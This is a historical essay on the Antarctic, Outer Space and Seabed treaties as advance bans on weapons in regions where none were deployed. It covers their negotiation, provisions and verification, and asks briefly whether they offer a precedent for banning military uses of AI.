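# Banning weapons from a place in advance: the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, and what they imply for AI

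## What it means to ban weapons from a place in advance

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned some or all weapons from regions where no state had yet deployed them. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom joined all three, and dozens of other governments followed. The Antarctic Treaty bars military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests everywhere south of 60 degrees south latitude. The Outer Space and Seabed treaties mainly bar nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and leave much other military activity in orbit and on the ocean floor lawful.

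Washington and Moscow agreed three times in twelve years to keep weapons out of places that held none. This is puzzling because over the same period they never agreed to give up a nuclear weapon that either already had. Atomic Archive's *Arms Control Treaties* lists a crisis hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but no limits on American and Soviet strategic forces until 1972, a year after the Seabed Treaty. Even those limits only froze or capped numbers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which obliged both sides to destroy a whole class of deployed nuclear missiles, followed in 1987. Weapons development also continued while the three agreements were being made. *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements* (1972), an article drawn from lectures at the Hague Academy of International Law, reports, citing US Senate hearings,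 that the United States announced 233 nuclear tests between August 1963 and June 1971.

### Preemptive bans and other kinds of arms control

A preemptive ban is a legal prohibition that states agree on before anyone has deployed the forbidden weapon, or before the forbidden activity has become common. A preemptive ban that covers a physical region closes a domain, meaning that it forbids some or all military activity throughout that region. The weapon need not be new. In 1959 both superpowers already had nuclear arsenals, but neither had stationed a warhead in Antarctica, in orbit or on the seabed.

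*Legal Restraints* sorts national arms policies into five types: arming for superiority, arming to deter, arms control, negotiated general disarmament, and unilateral disarmament. Its definition of arms control covers any measure that lowers the danger of war or slows an arms race, whether or not it removes any weapons, so it includes preemptive bans. Disarmament requires a government to dismantle forces it has paid for, and its rival has to worry about what it may have hidden. A cap on existing forces, such as the limit on antimissile systems that American and Soviet negotiators were working out in 1971, leaves the weapons in service but requires the two sides to agree on a number. A ban on putting weapons in a place that has none requires neither a schedule for destroying weapons nor an agreement on how many each side may keep.

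Rules on use are different again, because they govern conduct in war and can let states keep the weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their production or storage. According to *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements*, 39 states had joined the Protocol with reservations by the early 1970s, and 19 of them had promised only not to use such weapons first.

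The Non-Proliferation Treaty falls outside the definition used here, which covers only bans made before anyone has fielded the weapon in the way the ban forbids. Fielding a weapon means putting it into service with armed forces, as opposed to studying, testing or planning it. The treaty is a harder case because it stops most of its parties from acquiring a weapon they have never had, as a ban in advance would. But five states had already tested nuclear weapons by 1968, and the treaty let them keep what they had.

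The lawyers George Bunn and John Rhinelander called the Antarctic and Outer Space agreements "nonarmament" treaties. Bunn was general counsel to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency while governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, and Rhinelander was a legal adviser in later missile talks. Their letter in Arms Control Today, *Outer Space Treaty May Ban Strike Weapons*, described the aim as prohibiting military competition before it occurred. President Richard Nixon described a similar aim for the seabed in March 1969. He told his negotiators, in a message quoted in Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, that an agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start."

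### Demilitarization and denuclearization

"Nonarmament" can refer to two kinds of ban that differ in practice. Demilitarization bans bases, maneuvers and weapons of every kind in an area, while denuclearization bans nuclear weapons there and leaves other military activity lawful. The Antarctic Treaty demilitarizes Antarctica. The Seabed Treaty denuclearizes the seabed and also bans chemical and biological weapons there. The Outer Space Treaty demilitarizes the Moon and other celestial bodies, but in orbit it explicitly prohibits only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

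Lawyers have disputed the status of orbit ever since. *Legal Restraints* cites one commentator, Ambrosini, who read the treaty as demilitarizing space completely. Writing in Arms Control Today, Bunn and Rhinelander argued more narrowly that the treaty contains an overall rule that states must preserve space for peaceful purposes, and that its parties could permissibly interpret this rule to forbid orbiting lasers and other strike weapons. The negotiating record makes the broad reading hard to defend. In July 1966 the Iranian delegate pointed out that both the American and the Soviet drafts reserved only celestial bodies for peaceful uses. He suggested an amendment to add outer space, but the negotiators did not make it. Bunn and Rhinelander were in any case describing an interpretation that the parties might one day adopt, and they accepted that reconnaissance and communications satellites,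 already in use in 1967, would stay lawful under it.

Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Seabed Treaty defines weapons of mass destruction, but a United Nations commission had already defined them in August 1948. Its definition covered atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. Because the definition includes future weapons, the two treaties may cover weapons that nobody had invented when governments signed them.

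### The Cold War setting

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. In October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. These events quickly made space a military concern. An intercontinental missile typically climbs 500 to 800 miles above the Earth before falling on its target, but it does not normally enter orbit.

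That same year the Eisenhower administration proposed, with the support of Canada, France and the United Kingdom, that states make sure they send objects through space only for peaceful purposes. Taken literally, the proposal would have banned intercontinental missiles. By 1967 both superpowers had fielded such missiles in large numbers, and the Outer Space Treaty did not ban them.

Broader disarmament talks had a poor record by then. A League of Nations conference in 1932 had failed, and after the Second World War the United Nations occasionally considered drafts for "general and complete disarmament" with little prospect of agreement. Inspection was a large part of the trouble. Western governments wanted inspectors on the ground to confirm that the other side was carrying out any cuts, but Soviet negotiators called inspection before disarmament a form of espionage. The 1963 test ban got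 around this dispute by covering only explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which a state could hope to detect from outside. It omitted underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections for them. The United States put up its own satellites to watch for tests in space, at a cost of at least $200 million according to a source that *Legal Restraints* cites. Arms controllers use the term "national technical means" for such satellites and for the radars and other sensors that a state uses to check a rival from outside.

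Much of this diplomacy took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which first met in 1962. Each Cold War bloc had five seats and non-aligned states had eight, though France never took its seat. The American and Soviet delegates chaired the committee jointly. In 1969 it expanded and became the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. Of the three treaties banning weapons from a place, only the Seabed Treaty was negotiated there. Twelve states wrote the Antarctic Treaty at a conference in Washington, and the Outer Space Treaty took shape in the legal subcommittee of the United Nations space committee.

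### Resolutions and treaties

The United Nations General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, played a part in the space and seabed negotiations. Its resolutions are generally recommendations, though they can be binding on internal matters such as the United Nations budget. A state that votes for a resolution on weapons takes on no treaty obligation by doing so. A treaty binds the states that consent to it. A government usually signs first and then ratifies, often after a vote in its legislature, and the treaty enters into force once enough governments have ratified it.

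The rule against placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit appeared first in a resolution and later in a treaty. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1884, which called on states not to place such weapons in orbit. In December it adopted Resolution 1962, a declaration of legal principles for space. *Legal Restraints* cites a commentator who thought it relevant that Resolution 1884, unlike the December declaration, was not presented as a statement of legal principles. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Status of International Agreements Relating to Activities in Outer Space* (2020) records that the Assembly adopted the treaty text on 19 December 1966, that the treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and that it entered into force on 10 October 1967. The wording was therefore complete almost ten months before the treaty was in force for any state.

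Consent can take much longer. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* shows that Malaysia signed the Outer Space Treaty in February 1967 and ratified it on 21 October 2025. Colombia ratified in 2024 and attached a declaration that part of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground, belongs to Colombia. The United States, Russia, Japan and several European governments formally objected, arguing that the treaty forbids any state to appropriate outer space. Governments take this care because a treaty's wording creates obligations between them.

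A resolution cannot take the place of a treaty, but it can influence how states read one. Bunn and Rhinelander thought that the Assembly could pass a resolution formally interpreting the Outer Space Treaty and, if states disagreed, ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

### The three treaties compared

| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty | Seabed Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
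| Signature | 1 December 1959 | 27 January 1967 | 11 February 1971 |
| Entry into force | 23 June 1961 | 10 October 1967 | 18 May 1972 |
| Area | South of 60° south latitude | Outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies | Ocean floor and subsoil beyond a 12-nautical-mile coastal zone |
| Prohibitions | Military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests; nuclear explosions; disposal of radioactive waste | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or stationed elsewhere in space; on celestial bodies also bases, maneuvers and weapons tests | Weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed, and installations specifically for storing, testing or using them |
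| Still lawful | Military personnel and equipment for science and other peaceful purposes | Missiles passing through space; military satellites; by the letter of the text, conventional weapons in orbit | Submarines; listening devices; conventional installations; a coastal state's own weapons inside its 12-mile zone |
| Checks on compliance | Inspection of any station, installation, ship or aircraft at any time by observers from the main parties | Visits to stations on celestial bodies; consultation about harmful interference; no inspection in orbit | Observation of other states' seabed activities; consultation; referral to the UN Security Council |
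| Parties | 58 (January 2026) | 118 (October 2025) | 94 (2018) |

The Antarctic Treaty has 58 parties, 29 of which do substantial research on the continent and meet regularly to run the treaty system, according to *Environment* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Secure World Foundation (2025) counted 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty, and the Dutch Treaty Database has since recorded Latvia and Malaysia. Membership of all three treaties has grown considerably since late 1971, when, by the count in *Legal Restraints*, 16 states had joined the Antarctic Treaty, 60 had joined the Outer Space Treaty, and 19 had ratified the Seabed Treaty, which was not yet in force.

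The row on what stays lawful shows that the drafters worked around existing military activity, so each treaty banned in advance only military uses that had not yet begun. Armed forces were supplying Antarctic stations before 1959, and the Antarctic Treaty lets them continue. Missiles and reconnaissance satellites were in service before 1967, and the Outer Space Treaty bans neither. On the seabed, the Soviet Union at first wanted to prohibit all military activity, including the sensors that detect submarines, but the United States held out for a ban on weapons of mass destruction alone.

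None of the three treaties created an international inspectorate, so the parties have to check compliance themselves. The Antarctic Treaty has the strongest inspection rights, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that it has only a secretariat in Buenos Aires and no administrative body to oversee implementation. In orbit, where the Outer Space Treaty gives the parties no right of inspection, they depend on national technical means.

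### Two questions about the cases

Governments that fought over other kinds of arms control agreed to these bans easily. A common explanation is that states banned only weapons they had no wish to build, so the bans changed nothing. Some testimony from the time supports this. US Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance told senators in 1967 that nuclear weapons in orbit would be "inaccurate, costly, and dangerous" and less effective than existing missiles. But he also said that some of these drawbacks might disappear as technology advanced, which suggests that the United States was giving up at least a future option.

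The other question is whether the treaties restrained anyone. People who cite them as a precedent for banning a use of AI before armed forces have fielded it are relying on an answer to both questions. A ban that worked only because nobody wanted the weapon would be a poor model for a technology that many governments want. Compliance records can't settle this, because a treaty banning a weapon nobody wanted would have as few violations as one that restrained an ambitious program. Better evidence is what military planners studied, tested and asked for before their governments signed, and what happened to those programs afterwards.

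## The Antarctic Treaty of 1959

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, after more than a year of private preparation and nearly seven weeks of formal talks. Their delegates agreed from the start that nobody should test weapons in Antarctica. They could write a treaty only because they found a way to leave the ownership of the continent undecided. In the last two weeks, the talks nearly failed because of a dispute over nuclear explosions for civilian purposes.

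### Seven claims and two failed schemes

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which points towards South America. The United States recognized none of these claims. In 1924 its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had told Norway that explorers could not acquire polar territory by discovering it, because sovereignty required settlement and the climate made settlement impossible. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) treats this "Hughes Doctrine" as the foundation of all later American policy there.

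American officials nevertheless kept open the option of a claim. Between 1936 and 1958, Muntean reports, they quietly took steps that could support one, including the largest naval expedition ever sent to the continent. By 1957 they meant to go ahead, and they drafted a policy for the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defense policy. The draft, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*, described the immediate question as "not whether to assert a claim but when." They planned to announce the full American claim after an international science program ended. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson complained about the cost, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957).

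Two attempts at joint rule had failed by then. In 1948 the Truman administration proposed a multilateral arrangement for the continent, and every claimant except the United Kingdom and New Zealand rejected it at once. In February 1956 India suggested that the United Nations take up Antarctica, put it under international control and demilitarize it. The Indian plan was the first to include a ban on nuclear explosions there. *Cold Calculations* (2018), the historian Ryan Musto's study of archives in six countries, found that Indian officials feared an explosion might dislodge the ice cap and stop the monsoon. Nobody was planning such an explosion. American officials saw no scientific basis for the fear, but they would promise only that they had no plans "at present" to test weapons in Antarctica. The claimants pressed India to drop the idea, and India never brought the proposal before the General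 Assembly.

### The Geophysical Year and the Soviet stations

The International Geophysical Year, a joint research program of 67 nations, ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Twelve of the nations worked in Antarctica, and those with territorial claims there set their disputes aside while the program lasted. The Soviet Union used the program to build semi-permanent stations in the sector that Australia claimed. Once the program ended, no agreement would require the Soviet scientists to leave or the claimants to keep their disputes aside.

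American officials disagreed about whether to claim territory in Antarctica. According to minutes the State Department later published, General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told diplomats on 24 January 1958 that the Chiefs now wanted the country to be ready to assert claims. The Soviet Union, he said, might well assert its own. Paul Daniels, the department's special adviser on Antarctica, thought an American claim would offend allies without stopping the Soviet Union. He wanted a demilitarized continent under an international arrangement that included the Soviets. Those who agreed with him pointed out that the Soviets were already in Antarctica and that excluding them from a conference would not make them leave. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sided with Daniels and persuaded the reluctant Chiefs. In March 1958, less than a year after planning to announce a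 claim, President Dwight Eisenhower adopted a policy whose first aim was to prevent military use of Antarctica.

The worry about Soviet stations was partly about missiles. A State Department report of January 1959 noted that Antarctica lay less than 1,500 miles from South America and that a Soviet presence there could unsettle American allies. Herman Phleger, the lawyer who led the American delegation, later recalled that a missile with a range of 2,500 miles could reach southern Africa, South America, Australia and New Zealand from Antarctic bases, but he cited no Soviet plan to base missiles there. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's former national security adviser, said that the Defense Department accepted demilitarization only because it expected a great propaganda gain.

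### From the invitation to the conference

The State Department sounded out eleven governments on 24 March 1958, and Eisenhower sent them formal invitations in early May, which all eleven accepted. They were the seven claimants and Belgium, Japan, South Africa and the Soviet Union, the other countries most active in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year. In *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, Eisenhower said he wanted the cooperation of the Geophysical Year to continue after the program expired.

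Muntean gives two reasons why governments that had refused in 1948 agreed ten years later. The Geophysical Year had shown that rival states could work side by side on disputed ground. The United States had also taken up the Chilean jurist Julio Escudero's idea that claimants would keep their claims but not enforce them. Escudero later signed the treaty for Chile.

Before the conference, representatives of the twelve governments held 60 confidential meetings in Washington. They barely discussed nuclear activities, because some of them feared that the subject would cause a deadlock and prevent the conference from opening. In May 1959, a year after the invitation, American diplomats were still unsure whether the Soviets would agree to a date for the conference, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). Shortly before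 the opening on 15 October, *Conference on Antarctica* (1959), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that the working group had produced ten principles but no draft treaty, and that the sessions should last two or three weeks.

The United States and its allies deliberately kept the group small by negotiating outside the United Nations, which shut out the non-aligned states and every communist state except the Soviet Union. The *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* instructed the American delegation to resist any clause that would admit countries with a merely political interest in the continent. Daniels was thinking of the People's Republic of China, which he hoped would follow the treaty's rules but did not want as a member. The final text lets any member of the United Nations join, a rule that excluded Beijing at the time. Other states can join only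 if all the states that run the treaty consent. A state that joins later has a say in running the treaty only while it does substantial research in Antarctica.

The talks also benefited from a brief improvement in East–West relations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had visited the United States in September 1959. A British delegate wrote home that the Soviets were showing a tolerance that must be rare at international conferences.

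### How Article IV freezes the claims

Article IV protects three incompatible positions. A state that has claimed territory does not give up its claim by joining. A state with only a "basis of claim," which the United States and the Soviet Union believed they had, does not lose it. And no state has to change its position on recognizing anyone else's claim. So Argentina and the United Kingdom could both sign while each regarded the same land as its own, and the United States could sign while denying that either owned it.

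A second paragraph provides that nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim to territory, and that no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Building or closing a station therefore has no effect on a government's legal title.

A ban on military activity could hardly have worked without Article IV. States had traditionally established title by occupying land, and since 1924 the United States had held that a valid claim required settlement. A claimant that withdrew its soldiers while its rivals stayed would therefore have weakened its own case. Every Soviet hut would have strengthened a future Soviet claim, and the other governments would have had reason to match it. The claimants had shown in 1948 that they would not share territory they considered their own, and the superpowers would not sign a treaty that recognized the seven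 existing claims. Both groups could accept Article IV because it required no government to concede anything on sovereignty.

The same difficulty came up in smaller matters, such as which country's courts should try a crime in a disputed sector. The delegates settled that question only for inspectors, exchanged scientists and their staffs, who are under the jurisdiction of their own countries. For everyone else, the treaty requires the states concerned to consult.

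The treaty neither internationalized Antarctica nor settled who owns it, and according to the historian Peter Beck, some commentators have therefore regarded it as a lost opportunity. But twelve governments accepted it, and nothing in the record suggests that the claimants would have accepted either alternative. The treaty does not expire, so the freeze on claims has no end date. After thirty years, any of the states that run the treaty could ask for a conference to review it.

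### What "peaceful purposes" forbids

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature," but it defines neither phrase. The official text, in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), lists bases, maneuvers and weapons tests only as examples, so an unlisted military measure can also be unlawful. The treaty does not use the words "nuclear weapons." The State Department had told its delegates to avoid an express prohibition, reasoning that a general ban on military activity already covered such weapons. It also feared that a list of permitted uses would hamper the American armed forces' peaceful work on the continent.

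The armed forces did considerable work supporting science in Antarctica, which is why the second paragraph of Article I lets them continue. American scientists there depended on the Defense Department for transport and supplies. According to an American policy paper of 1959, the department was committing men and money to programs that were not mainly its own concern. In 1960 the administration gave the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, the main role in managing research and left the armed forces to support it. Whether the treaty allows an activity therefore depends on its purpose. A military aircraft may fly fuel to a research station, but its crew may not practice bombing on the ice. Each government must tell the others in advance about any military personnel or equipment it is sending, and the treaty's inspectors can check what arrives.

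Under Article VI, the treaty applies to the area south of 60 degrees South, including the ice shelves. Much of that area is ocean, where all states have the right to navigate under international law. The article says that the treaty does not affect any state's rights on the high seas, which considerably narrows the ban at sea. *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019) notes that the treaty defers to the law of the sea, which allows ships carrying nuclear weapons to pass through. In mid-November, Argentina proposed extending the ban on nuclear explosions to the high seas south of 60 degrees, but the United States persuaded it to withdraw the proposal.

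### The dispute over nuclear explosions

In the late 1950s many scientists expected nuclear explosions to become a civilian tool. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare to study their use, and enthusiasts proposed them for digging canals, deepening harbors and extracting minerals. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, also hoped the program would make the public more accepting of weapons tests. At talks in Geneva on a nuclear test ban, the United States and the United Kingdom wanted to exempt these "peaceful" explosions, while the Soviet Union wanted to prohibit them.

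On 19 October, four days into the Washington conference, the Argentine delegate Adolfo Scilingo surprised the others by proposing to ban all nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Musto shows that the United States opposed this more firmly than any other country. Phleger argued that a treaty promising freedom of research should not deny scientists a tool they might need, and that the question should be handled in Geneva. The British, French and Soviet delegates agreed that the conference was the wrong place for it, and Argentina withdrew its proposal the next day.

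The other southern states kept pressing the issue. Australia warned that the wind would carry fallout from Antarctica directly over millions of its people, though it was letting Britain test nuclear weapons on its own soil. On 28 October Argentina and Australia offered a compromise under which a state could set off a non-military explosion, or dispose of radioactive waste, after notifying and consulting the other parties. The United States accepted because consultation gave nobody a veto.

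The Soviet Union was the only delegation to object. Phleger reported to Washington, in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, that the Soviets wanted either to end the clause at the word "Antarctica," which would make it a complete ban, or to have no clause at all. They argued that a loophole for civilian explosions would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. They were right on the technical point, because nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, so a state could have tested a weapon and called the test peaceful. Argentina, Chile and New Zealand said at the same meeting that they also preferred a complete ban, but they had assumed that the nuclear powers would never accept one. They kept supporting the compromise, which baffled the Soviet delegate Grigory Tunkin.

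Domestic politics led Argentina to seek a permanent ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica. President Arturo Frondizi had told an American diplomat that he was satisfied with the safeguards, but his foreign ministry disagreed. The United States had exploded nuclear devices high above the South Atlantic a year earlier, in a series called Argus, and Argentine officials said the public was still alarmed. Local elections were due in March. On 10 November the Argentine congress resolved that no nuclear explosions should take place in Antarctica, and the next day the delegation moved for a permanent ban. The American diplomat suspected that the foreign ministry had stirred up some of the public alarm it cited.

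Meanwhile the Soviets offered to allow explosions if every party with a vote consented in advance. This angered Phleger, because American governments had refused since 1946 to give the Soviets a veto in any disarmament agreement. But his colleague Larkin Farinholt, a science adviser, warned that the United States might soon appear to be "fighting to have nuclear explosions in the Antarctic." State Department officials also belatedly noticed that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any special interest in using explosions there. The department gave Phleger permission to accept the Soviet offer.

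On 17 November the Soviets changed position again and proposed a complete ban that would be superseded by any later international agreement on nuclear energy that all the parties had joined. They had earlier rejected a similar Australian idea, and their proposal met with stunned silence. Phleger concluded that he could have a treaty only if he gave up the right to explosions, and on 24 November he accepted the proposal, saying he did so solely for the sake of a treaty. Meanwhile, Papers Past's *Ban On Antarctic Military A-Tests*, an agency report from Washington dated 19 November, had described a different outcome, an agreement to allow scientific explosions by unanimous consent. Australia, Britain, Japan and South Africa were still pushing for that exception in the last week, but the Soviets refused it. The Soviets also turned against the clause on later agreements, which they had proposed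 themselves. According to the Australian delegation, Tunkin gave way on the clause after finding himself outnumbered eleven to one. All twelve countries agreed on the text on 28 November, three days before the signing.

Article V bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica and the disposal of radioactive waste there. A later international agreement on nuclear energy can replace the ban only if every state with a vote in running the treaty has joined it, so any one of those states can keep the ban by staying out.

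The article does not ban nuclear power, and from 1962 to 1972 the United States ran a reactor at McMurdo Station, its largest Antarctic base. The reactor had 438 recorded malfunctions, and inspectors found cracks in it in 1972. The rule on waste barred the Americans from burying the reactor on site, so they shipped it home. They then spent several summers removing contaminated soil, most of which they buried north of Los Angeles.

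In Musto's account, Argentina and its neighbors demanded a total nuclear ban, and the American delegation gave in when it saw that the whole treaty was at risk. This corrects an older picture in which the two superpowers cooperated to make Antarctica free of nuclear weapons and explosions. The evidence on Soviet motives is thinner because it comes mostly from Western files. Phleger suspected that Moscow wanted either no nuclear article or one that would help it in Geneva, while British officials thought the Soviets feared an American weapons test in disguise.

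### From special case to precedent

The Eisenhower administration first regarded Antarctica as a special case. Three days before the conference opened, the Defense Department told the State Department that it could accept the treaty only if it set no precedent for the peaceful uses of outer space. Sputnik had been launched two years earlier, and the Defense Department did not want a rule against "measures of a military nature" extended to orbit. Diplomats also wanted to keep the treaty separate because the United States was rejecting Soviet-bloc proposals for nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, where it relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. By mid-November the State Department had concluded that a ban on an uninhabited continent would not affect places like Central Europe.

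Testifying to the Senate in June 1960, however, Phleger called the treaty "a precedent in disarmament, prohibition of nuclear explosions, and the law of space." He was answering critics such as Senator Clair Engle of California, who thought that Antarctica's isolation might make it a good nuclear test site and that explosions could open harbors there. Phleger may also have had in mind a warning in an unsigned paper in his files. The United States had always offered to ban nuclear explosions under proper inspection, according to the paper, and the Soviets would question its good faith if it now rejected a treaty that did exactly that. The Senate approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21. Opponents doubted that the Soviets would keep to it and regretted that the United States had never claimed territory in Antarctica.

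The Defense Department's condition did not hold for long. The treaty does not mention outer space, so later governments were free to draw the comparison. In May 1962 the American delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks cited the Antarctic rules on nuclear activities as a possible model for space.

Musto (2019), in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, concludes that the Antarctic Treaty broadly inspired later agreements but that regional differences limited what negotiators could copy. The Outer Space Treaty follows it most closely in its rules for the Moon and other celestial bodies, which repeat the prohibitions in Article I of the Antarctic Treaty in nearly the same words. Otherwise, each superpower wanted to copy the provisions that suited it. In the space negotiations, the United States asked for unrestricted inspections like those in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union secured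 visits by prior arrangement. The Soviet Union also tried, unsuccessfully, to extend Antarctica's demilitarization to the seabed by banning all military activity there.

### Latin America and the Arctic

Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. Their diplomats thought the Antarctic Treaty offered little guidance, because it had denuclearized an area "of eternal snow" while they were dealing with densely populated countries. The Latin American agreement shows that governments can ban nuclear weapons from a place where people live. Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, it did not demilitarize the area it covered, and its members kept their armies.

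The Arctic is the region physically most similar to Antarctica. In 1957 the United States suggested an inspection zone there, in reply to a Soviet proposal to ban training flights with nuclear weapons. American officials expected either to see Soviet nuclear activity or to win a propaganda victory if Moscow refused. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, answered that photographs of the region would show only "ice, snow and polar bears." People have proposed an Arctic version of the Antarctic Treaty since 1959. A former New Zealand disarmament minister, for example, has called for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Arctic on the Antarctic model.

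The legal position in the Arctic is almost the reverse of that in the Antarctic. The Hughes Doctrine originally covered both poles, but Muntean notes that it soon lost relevance in the Arctic, where indigenous peoples had long lived, states held land next to their existing territory, and other governments rarely contested the claims. An Arctic treaty could not set sovereignty aside as Article IV does, because Russia and the United States would be accepting restrictions on their own soil.

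American and Russian nuclear submarines have also patrolled Arctic waters for decades, so a ban would have to remove forces already there, whereas the Antarctic Treaty only kept a demilitarized continent as it was. Melting ice is opening sea routes and access to oil and gas, and Musto reports that both countries have increased their military operations in response. The region's existing institutions offer little help. The Arctic Council, where eight states meet with indigenous organizations, has a mandate that excludes military matters, and in 2008 the five states bordering the Arctic Ocean declared that they saw no need for a comprehensive new legal regime to govern it.

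## From General Assembly resolutions to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit took just over six years to go from a presidential speech to a signed treaty. Twelve governments had settled the rules for Antarctica at a single conference, but governments agreed on the rules for space in steps, and they left weapons out of the first principles. From October 1963 until October 1967 the ban was only a General Assembly recommendation, and declassified American minutes show that officials in Washington wanted it to be only a recommendation.

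### Eisenhower's proposal and Resolution 1721

President Eisenhower took the idea to the General Assembly on 22 September 1960, less than ten months after the Antarctic Treaty was signed. In his *Address Before the 15th General Assembly of the United Nations* (1960), he argued that governments had just put Antarctica off limits to military preparations and could do the same in space because no country yet had vested interests there. "Barriers to agreement are now lower than they will ever be again," he said. He reminded the delegates that in 1946 the Soviet Union had turned down an American plan for international control of atomic energy.

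Eisenhower asked states to agree that nobody could claim a celestial body, engage in warlike activities on one, or station weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space. He also wanted a program of peaceful cooperation under the United Nations. The 1967 treaty contains versions of all these ideas, but it omits his condition for the weapons ban, that the United Nations verify every launch in advance.

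President John F. Kennedy repeated the proposal in his speech to the Assembly a year later, excerpted as *A "Peace Race" Proposal for Nuclear Disarmament*. But his administration offered it as part of a plan for general and complete disarmament, so it depended on a much larger agreement that nobody expected soon.

The Assembly acted first on the questions that did not involve weapons. Resolution 1721, the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961), commended two principles to states "for their guidance." The first was that international law applies in space. The second was that space and celestial bodies are free for all states to explore and use, and that no state can appropriate them. The Assembly also asked governments to report their launches to a public UN registry. The rule on ownership was much simpler than the Antarctic Treaty's freeze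 on claims, because nobody had claimed the Moon and the Assembly could rule out such claims altogether.

### Starfish Prime and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

While diplomats discussed principles, both superpowers exploded nuclear weapons in space. The United States carried out five such tests between 1958 and 1962, and the Soviet Union four in 1961 and 1962. Military scientists wanted to know whether the radiation and electrical effects could disable missiles, radars and satellites.

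The largest of these tests was Starfish Prime, in which the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton warhead about 248 miles above the Pacific on 9 July 1962. The flash lit the sky over Hawaii, roughly 900 miles from the launch site, and the electrical pulse put out hundreds of streetlamps on Oahu. The damage in orbit lasted longer. According to Buono's history of American space diplomacy, *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), electrons from the explosion joined the Earth's natural radiation belts and damaged the solar cells of at least six satellites. These included the American communications satellite Telstar 1, the Soviet Kosmos 5 and Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1.

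Less than a month later Kennedy asked his advisers whether more tests would make a flight to the Moon too dangerous. He told them not to hold any test that might interfere with the next astronaut's flight, and to cut others from the schedule if they could. He said there was little point in complaining to the Russians about electrons in orbit and then adding more. The Soviet Union, which had exploded its own weapons in space the year before and would do so again that October, accused the United States of spreading the arms race into space.

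Buono argues that Starfish Prime changed how people saw space, from a frontier for adventure and prestige to an environment that could be polluted. The test also showed that a nuclear explosion in orbit harms every satellite that passes through the radiation, including those of the country that set it off. Each superpower therefore had its own reason to stop testing there, whether or not it trusted the other.

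The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed on 5 August 1963, after ten days of talks in Moscow. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. A state could still put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but it could no longer test one there. The treaty showed that Washington would accept a ban without inspectors if it could watch for violations from outside. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Two weeks after that vote, American officials met to decide what to do about bombs in orbit.

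### From an inspected ban to a declaration

The American position had been moving for more than a year by then. In the spring of 1962 Canada's foreign minister surprised the American delegation in Geneva by proposing a ban on nuclear weapons in space, separate from the plan for general disarmament. A committee of officials in Washington advised Kennedy to oppose it because it did not provide for inspections. Kennedy asked whether they had considered a ban that each side would verify with its own national technical means. They had not fully studied one, so he sent them back to do so. He wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that such a declaration might be in the American interest if nothing better was available.

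Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric made the policy public on 5 September 1962, in a speech in South Bend, Indiana. "We have no program to place any weapons of mass destruction into orbit," he said. He argued that nothing would encourage the Soviet Union to build such weapons more than an American program would, but warned that the United States would follow if the Soviets went first. The speech described only American plans, which a later administration could change, and no other government had agreed to anything. But it was useful a year later, when the American ambassador to the United Nations could present the draft of Resolution 1884 as existing American policy.

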